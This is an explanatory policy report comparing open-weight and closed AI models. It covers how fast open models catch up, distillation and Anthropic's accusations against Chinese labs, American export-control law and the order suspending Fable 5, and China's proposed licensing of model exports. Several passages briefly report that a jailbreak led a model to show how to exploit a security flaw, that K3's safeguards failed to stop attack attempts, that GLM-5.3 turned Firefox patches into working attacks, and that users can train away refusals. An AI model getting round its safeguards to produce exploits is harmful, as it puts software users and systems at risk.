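Some tests are too easy to separate the leading models. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on a public set of graduate-level science questions. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

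Developers can also tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models' lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Part of that difference may arise because evaluators with private questions often use outside hosting companies to avoid sending the questions to the developer, and some of these companies run open models badly.

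The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose an open model, on the day it is released, matches a four-month-old closed model, and nobody publishes a better open model for the next three months. By the end of that period, the lag has grown to seven months. UK AISI's method would give four months, while a daily average like Epoch's would give about five and a half.

All these figures measure the time since a closed model's release. The developer may have finished that model months earlier, or may have a stronger unreleased one. The true lag behind the leading laboratories' best models is therefore probably longer.

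Epoch's estimate of the gap rose from about three months to four, but this is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the method changed and the new figure lies within the old confidence interval. UK AISI's lower figures for 2026 are also weak evidence that open models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result, from October 2026, that puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

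The lag between open and closed models is different from the lag between China and the United States, though news reports often confuse the two. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. But some of the best open models in that period were American, including Meta's. The lag between open and closed models also depends on which companies choose to publish their models. Meta has moved towards closed models since 2024, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. China's government has since proposed licensing exports of advanced models, which could make Chinese companies publish less.

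### Mansfield's study of industrial secrets

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries on how quickly ordinary industrial technology reached competitors. Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year. They learned from staff who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, suppliers, customers, professional meetings and patent applications.

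A rival that knew how a product worked still had to build prototypes, equip a factory and sometimes find a way around a patent before it had a product of its own. AI capabilities spread very quickly by comparison, since developers of open models have matched closed models' scores in less time than the firms Mansfield studied took just to learn how a rival's product worked.

The comparison is rough because Mansfield relied on firms' own estimates, and similar test scores don't make two products equal. AI developers also have an advantage over the manufacturers he studied, because they can try a hosted model on the day it launches and measure their own against it with the same public tests.

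### How cheaper training erodes a lead

Training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper as researchers improve their methods and processors give more computing for the money. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a run that costs $100 million today will cost this much after t years:

cost = $100 million / g^t

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the run costs $10 million |
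|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | $56 million | $31 million | $17 million | 47 months |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 25 months |
| 6 | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million | 15 months |

Estimates of g vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, or between 1.8 and 5.3 across their range of 5 to 14 months. Their estimate covers only better methods, so cheaper processors would raise g.

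Other comparisons give similar numbers. Moonshot claims that K3 uses computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. The cost of matching GPT-2 also fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2026. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher with less than a sixth of the training computation, by Epoch AI's estimates. This implies that the computation needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

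A value near 3 is therefore reasonable, but the right number depends on the task. Some methods save more on large training runs than on small ones. Developers may also save money by training on another model's answers (distillation), so an estimate of g can include some of that effect.

Falling costs help everyone, including the leaders, who can spend the savings on a stronger model. Falling costs also let a poorer company match an old model, but they don't explain how it does so within a few months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If a follower could afford only a tenth of a leader's training run, it would have to wait about 25 months to match it at g = 3, or 15 months at g = 6.

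Companies spend much of their computing budget on experiments and on serving customers, so the difference between their training runs may be smaller. Even a threefold difference would take a year to close at g = 3, or about seven months at g = 6. Unless costs are falling faster than most of these estimates suggest, open developers must have some other help.

### Papers, independent research and staff

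Open developers publish many methods and designs that others can use. DeepSeek has described methods that reduce the memory a model needs and simplify its training, and Moonshot's report on K3 gives competitors another design to study. The leading closed laboratories can read these papers too. Publication therefore helps open developers keep up with one another, but does less to close the gap with a closed laboratory that can apply the same ideas with more processors.

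Competitors can also learn from a result whose method is secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but disclosed little about its training. When DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, it already knew that the approach worked. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

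Independent research must account for part of the progress. A company with few processors has a strong reason to look for methods that use less computing power, and it may take risks that a company with a much larger training run would avoid. But researchers need processors to test their ideas, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI both use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they are developing many of their methods themselves. If they could copy finished methods from the leaders, they would not need so many experiments.

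Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, and Mansfield also identified them as one of the main channels. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI. People also move in the other direction. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes probably spread some important know-how, but they are unlikely to favour Chinese developers overall.

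### How distillation works

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. Training reduces this quantity, where p_T(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and p_S(w) is the student's:

L = −Σ p_T(w) log p_S(w)

If the teacher gives "rain" a probability of 70%, "snow" 25% and "sand" almost none, the student learns that "rain" is the most likely word and that "snow" is a reasonable alternative. This teaches it more than a single correct answer would.

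Customers of a hosted model usually see its text but not its probabilities, so a developer without the probabilities trains the student to predict the words the teacher wrote. Epoch considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but most people now use it. The written answers can be very useful, especially if they show how the teacher solved each problem, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

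DeepSeek did this openly with its own model. It used R1's answers to train several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

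The student models learned a great deal, but the smaller ones lost much of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad abilities severalfold, and for narrow skills by much more, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A student may also do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. Developers still need a lot of trial-and-error training to produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

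### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If the exchanges were of similar length for all three companies, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1 billion. On these figures, Claude's answers could have helped MiniMax and Moonshot considerably, but they are a much weaker explanation for DeepSeek's progress.

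Anthropic can see what customers asked Claude, but not what a competitor later put into its training data. A company might send a rival's model millions of questions to evaluate it or build a product on it, but Anthropic can look for patterns that would make little sense for ordinary use. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have neither Anthropic's logs nor the accused companies' training records.

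The US government responded to K3 by testing it. CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. They reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The assessment covers what K3 can do and how it compares with other models, but not whether Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

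### What evidence separates the explanations

Release dates rule out some kinds of copying. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Moonshot launched K3 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5. A large training run takes months, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before either model was public. It could have used a few weeks of Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, or answers from older Claude models throughout. But K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding cannot have come from GPT-5.6 Sol's public answers.

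Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year (g = 3), that would account for a factor of only about 1.7 over that time. Better design, distillation or tuning to the tests would have to account for the remaining factor of almost seven. However, the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and a large error in it could remove much of the difference.

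Uneven results are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak cyber results. Closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers can learn little about attacks from them. But GLM-5.2 was four months behind on CAISI's cyber tests and six months behind overall. If Z.ai had relied heavily on distillation, this explanation would predict a larger gap in cyber than overall. K3's weak cyber results could also mean that Moonshot concentrated on website coding.

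A company could test how much a rival's answers help by training two otherwise identical models, one with those answers and one without. Moonshot has little reason to publish such a test. Outsiders may learn more when a leading laboratory keeps a strong model private. If open developers match that model after the usual few months, they must have done so without its answers, though they could still have used other models' answers.

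The evidence so far supports a mixture of causes. Independent research and shared methods must have contributed a good deal, because distillation alone does not produce a model as strong as K3. Distillation probably shortened the work for some companies, but nobody outside them can say by how many months.

### From test scores to use

A model can match a rival's scores long before many people use it for the same work. K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, the compression that helped put LLaMA on laptops. Holding them would require ten Nvidia H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and users' text would need more memory. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company.

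A person with a good home computer waits longer for similar abilities than a company that can rent a data centre, because the home computer can run only smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

Once someone provides the hardware, open models can be much cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running an open model may differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did not get as far as the others, so its low price is less of an advantage for difficult work.

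Businesses also need software that connects the model to their files, engineers who can fix it when it fails, and enough confidence in it to change how they work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release. That is surely an exaggeration, but it shows that a strong score can mean little for sales. They think GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. Anthropic may still keep customers who have built their work around Claude.

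Some uses of a model don't require customers or performance equal to the best model's. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. GLM-5.3 could do this even though it was six to seven months behind the leading closed models at the time.

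## American export controls and the exemption for published information

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, so a government that wants to keep a capability from foreign rivals has to act before publication or control something other than the file. The United States has mainly used export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses but exempt most information that is already public. In 2025 and 2026, the department applied the regulations to closed models, first in a rule on weights and then in a letter about two of Anthropic's models.

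### When sharing knowledge counts as an export

Emailing a design to a factory abroad is an export, and so is carrying it across the border on a laptop. Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a laboratory in California shows a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, the regulations treat the design as exported to Brazil. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

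Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release", which has to reveal something about the technology. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. For example, an engineer who walks past a locked server has not received the weights stored on it.

BIS's *Part 734* extends the regulations to almost every item in the United States and to American items abroad. But a covered item needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one. This can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they plan to do with it.

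### The exemption for published information

Published information falls outside the regulations. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal rules (eCFR), defines this as unclassified technology and software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It lists public libraries, open conferences and websites anyone can visit as examples of ways to publish. The exemption also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that an author sends to reviewers, co-authors or conference organisers, provided the author intends them to become public if accepted. Separate exclusions cover fundamental research, university courses and patents.

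A researcher at an American company who submits a conference paper on a cheaper way to train language models can send the manuscript to a reviewer in China without a licence, because she intends to publish it. After the organisers post the paper online, anyone may share it. The exemption does not cover training settings that she leaves out of the paper and privately tells a foreign engineer. Whether she needs a licence to share those depends on whether another rule controls that knowledge.

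Putting code in a public repository also publishes it, but sharing the same code with 20 colleagues in a private repository does not. A licence that forbids users to pass code on restricts its further dissemination, so the code may not count as published even if anyone can download it.

Weights on a private server are not published, so they remain subject to the regulations. Giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review, but the company needs a licence only if some rule controls those weights. If the company posts the same weights for anyone to download and share, they leave the scope of the regulations, so it doesn't need a licence to post them, even if it would have needed one to send them privately to a laboratory in Beijing.

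The text of the exemption does not address leaks. Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but someone leaked it in a torrent that anyone could download. A court would have to decide whether a file counts as published when its owner never agreed to make it public.

The government can also exclude particular kinds of published file from the exemption. Code that is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun remains subject to the regulations even after someone posts it online. So does published encryption software that fails to meet certain conditions. BIS could try to exclude weights in the same way, which would let it punish an American developer who posted them without permission but would not delete any copies abroad.

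### The encryption cases

The exception for encryption software comes from a dispute in the 1990s that also raised whether code is speech. At the time, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle together with its source code. The department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, gave him the right to publish.

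In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption software from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, but it remained subject to different rules from other software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still excluded it from the official guidance on publication and conferences. BIS still treats a printed book of encryption source code as outside the regulations and the same code on a disk as subject to them, although anyone can produce the electronic version by scanning or retyping the book.

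In May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place, which American courts seldom accept. It also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and denied applicants review by a court. The majority did not say that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read.

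The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the panel never ruled. Bernstein's victory is therefore not binding precedent, although lawyers still cite the reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They also said the government may regulate what code does when a computer runs it, if the regulation serves a substantial interest, such as national security, and restricts no more speech than necessary. Because the export rules had changed,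 the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

### Whether weights are speech

Neither case concerned model weights, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A developer can argue that publishing them communicates a research result in the form that other researchers need. Specialists use software to examine weights and learn how a model works, and the Sixth Circuit did not require code to be understandable to the general public. The developer could also point to the creative choices behind the model, as in the argument for copyright. Requiring a licence to publish weights would closely resemble the licence requirement that Bernstein challenged.

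The government can reply that nobody reads weights to find out what a developer thinks. Most people who download them want to run the model, so weights look more like object code than source code. This makes the case for protecting weights weaker than Bernstein's, but the question is still open because the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected. Even if weights are speech, the government could win under the Sixth Circuit's test by showing that a restriction aimed at what the model does is narrow enough and serves a strong security interest.

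Vagle recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, however courts eventually answer the question. The faults that the Ninth Circuit found suggest that these protections might include clear criteria and a firm deadline for officials, and a right for developers to challenge a refusal in court.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and controlled the weights of certain closed models. The control on weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual processor calculations. A processor completing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach this threshold. At $2 an hour, training would cost about $140 million, roughly 70 times as much as training the largest LLaMA at the same hourly rate.

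Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would normally have refused one for destinations outside a short list of allied countries, according to National Law Review. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad in facilities built around American chips. It exempted open models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. That exemption was consistent with the older one for published information, and a licence requirement could not have stopped foreigners from using weights they had already downloaded.

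The chip industry objected strongly. Ned Finkle, a vice president at Nvidia, said the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers and do nothing for American security. The trade group ITI complained that the government had rushed a complex rule without consulting enough of the people affected. These statements were mainly about chips and offered little argument against the control on weights.

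Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have "stifled American innovation". But the announcement only stopped BIS from enforcing it. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that GAO, Congress's auditor, found the rule still in the federal code because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps required to repeal it. In principle, BIS could have enforced the control on model weights without writing a new rule.

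Formal rescission came in a new rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the rule's scheduled effective date. The rule's main provisions concern chips and data centres.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the government ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

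The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS can send one without publishing it or asking for comments. In April 2025 the bureau had used such a letter to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and the only public record of it was Nvidia's filing with the financial regulator.

The letter to Anthropic cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries and a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). But the restriction covered foreigners from every country, including close allies, and the letter did not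 identify the intelligence uses the models made possible.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak had made the model point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that a bipartisan group of House members had already asked whether Anthropic's competitors should expect the same treatment.

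### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Harvard Law Review doubts that the regulations gave the Commerce Department this power. A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. On this view, a foreigner who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay has used Anthropic's technology but has not received it.

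The department could respond that access reveals some of the technology because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though skilled programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. The comparison weakens the department's argument, though a court might find it less persuasive if distillation proved much easier than reverse engineering.

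Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained the information someone needs to make a controlled item. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items. A rule based on dangerous answers would also do little to justify stopping a foreigner from using the model to correct an essay.

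Some people who favour export controls on AI have been wary of applying them to foreigners in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from these deemed-export controls because of the likely effect on American business. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and the June order kept those at Anthropic from using the company's newest models.

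The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. On 26 June, before any reported ruling, Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted its controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, which the department's AI testers had examined. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

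### Why a downloaded model has no switch

The June order worked within hours because every answer from Fable 5 came from servers that Anthropic controlled. When a customer sends a question, the servers check the account, run the model and return the text. Anthropic can refuse at the account check, and the customer has no copy of the model to run instead.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can perform all these steps on his own computer, even offline, so the developer receives no request that it could refuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get around built-in safeguards by training the model further or jailbreaking it. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on the Tuesday, an order on the Friday could have made the company take down its own copy, but people who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them.

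When a government switches off a hosted model, it gives customers a reason to avoid the next one. At a G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could turn off access overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them would be damaged. Hospitals, banks and governments may accept a somewhat weaker model if they can keep a copy.

### Release decisions and hosting

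Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right points. The earliest is the decision to release, when a government could require a licence or a safety review. This is the only way to keep the file itself from spreading.

An article in Just Security objects that export controls would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This argument is weaker if China's proposed export licences keep its developers from publishing. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, considers restrictions a greater danger than the models,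 because open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt.

Another argument for restricting release is economic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, claims that open-weight models discourage investment in more advanced ones, which is close to Romer's point about paying for designs. OpenAI competes with open models, but Ball's argument does not depend on his employer's interest. The International Center for Law & Economics says Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and wants a mixture of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

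An article in Tech Policy Press also argues for a narrower rule. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Developers could do this by testing a model before release and leaving dangerous material out of its training data. They could not rely as heavily on a model's refusals, since users can train these away.

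Most people cannot run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home, and hosting companies are easier to find than individual users. A government could therefore make such a model much harder to use by forbidding American companies to host it. Lawfare reports that legal liability for hosting Chinese models was under discussion and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called sanctions "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

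Such a measure could affect a great deal of use by putting pressure on a few intermediaries. In mid-2026, according to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. But users had also downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Qwen. Even if American law made these models harder to find on American sites, companies with their own processors could keep using their copies, and foreign hosts could offer the models to everyone else.

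### Computing power and services

Chips are physical goods, so a government can count them and stop them at a border. But Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent this. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

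BIS measures a chip's power by multiplying the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second by two, and then by the number of bits in each calculation. By this measure, expressed in trillions, an Nvidia H100 or H200 scores 15,832, and the threshold for a data centre is 12 million. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a data centre would need 758 of these processors, or 334 of the newer B200s, to exceed the threshold.

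The 2025 rule restricts training much more than use. A company with 757 H200 processors, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations named in the rule. But the same processors could hold about 75 copies of Kimi K3, whose compressed weights fit on ten H200s. A company that cannot rent enough computing power to train a leading model may still be able to run one that someone else has published.

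The rule also leaves ways to obtain more computing power. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it counts the capacity of separate centres together only if they are linked. BIS had tried a different approach in January 2026 for exports of H200-class chips to China, asking cloud companies to promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips. Such a promise applies before the weights are published, but to enforce it BIS would have to find out that someone had broken it.

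The legal authority for the November rule is uncertain for much the same reason as the authority for the June letter. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such services. BIS issued the rule although the bill had not become law by 18 November, when the firm published its analysis.

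The Treasury Department has clearer authority over services. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and it could use similar sanctions to stop American companies from hosting, maintaining or adapting a model for a particular customer. But the law behind many of these sanctions forbids restrictions on "informational materials". The main export-control law has no such protection. Legion Legaltech has argued that Fable and its answers count as informational materials. If courts agreed, published weights might count too, and the Treasury would then have to limit its sanctions to services around a model and leave the weights unrestricted.

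## China's 2026 proposal to license exports of advanced models

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on the country's most advanced AI models. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to publish the weights of certain models, though the Commerce Ministry says it would issue one almost immediately. An American company needs no export licence to post weights for anyone to download.

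### Announcement 48

The proposal, Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Fourteen would be banned from export, and the other 26 would need a licence. Of the AI technologies, 6 would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm.

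The government has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets. It added battery technologies in July 2025. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in those technologies.

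*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reproduces the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers about the proposal. The ministry warned that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malware against infrastructure, defence and government systems. It compared its plan to controls in other major economies. It also said the plan was not aimed at any country and that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely.

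One part took effect immediately and requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register with the ministry first. Exports already under way on 16 October must be registered too. A company has to register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. ChinaTalk (2026) says that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a requirement. It links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Chinese officials used an investment review to reverse the sale, and they could now use export controls against a similar deal.

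The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal. This is only weak evidence that the ministries had not finalised them by then, because law firms can publish articles weeks after finishing them. For example, JT&N's article is dated 17 November but covers documents only up to 17 October.

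### What the draft would control

For large models, the draft covers the finished weights, key checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the underlying source code, the architecture design, and techniques for improving training and making a model run faster. A company that kept its weights in China but emailed its training code to a partner in Singapore could therefore be exporting controlled technology.

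These items need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The first number also appeared in the American rule of January 2025. The third condition refers to public results from "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, how much people use it, safety, training efficiency or "others".

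A separate entry covers models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. A company would need a licence to export such a model even if the data itself stayed in China. JT&N describes two exceptions. One is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total, the model does not reproduce it, the developer takes suitable security measures, and the data does not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned. A model that qualifies for an exception would still need a licence if it met any of the three conditions above.

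The prohibited exports include models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, and AI agents for military or central government systems. They also include AI that writes malicious code and disguises it from security software, if it performs well enough to attack such systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence, perhaps because defenders use it too.

### Three models and three thresholds

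No Chinese model that developers had released by 20 October is thought to have reached 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. The other two conditions affect several current models:

| Model | 10^26 operations | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Below | Above, at 2.8 trillion | First in a front-end coding ranking in July |
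| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | Below | Above, at 2.4 trillion | Depends on the ranking |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Below | Below | First in use on OpenRouter in October |

The first two conditions give different answers because the largest Chinese models, with their mixture-of-experts designs, use only some of their parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations, C, from the active parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training text, D:

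C ≈ 6 × N × D

The name of Alibaba's model indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By this rule, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would need only about 7 trillion. A limit on operations alone would therefore miss the kind of very large model that companies with few processors prefer to build.

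The third condition could cover DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model exceeds neither numerical limit, but it was the most used on OpenRouter, as the policy analyst Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The draft doesn't say whether OpenRouter's ranking counts. Colville thinks it might, since state media outlets Xinhua and People's Daily cite it as evidence of Chinese models' popularity abroad. If it does, a developer could need a licence because its model is cheap and popular, even if many others are more capable.

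### Avoiding and stretching the limits

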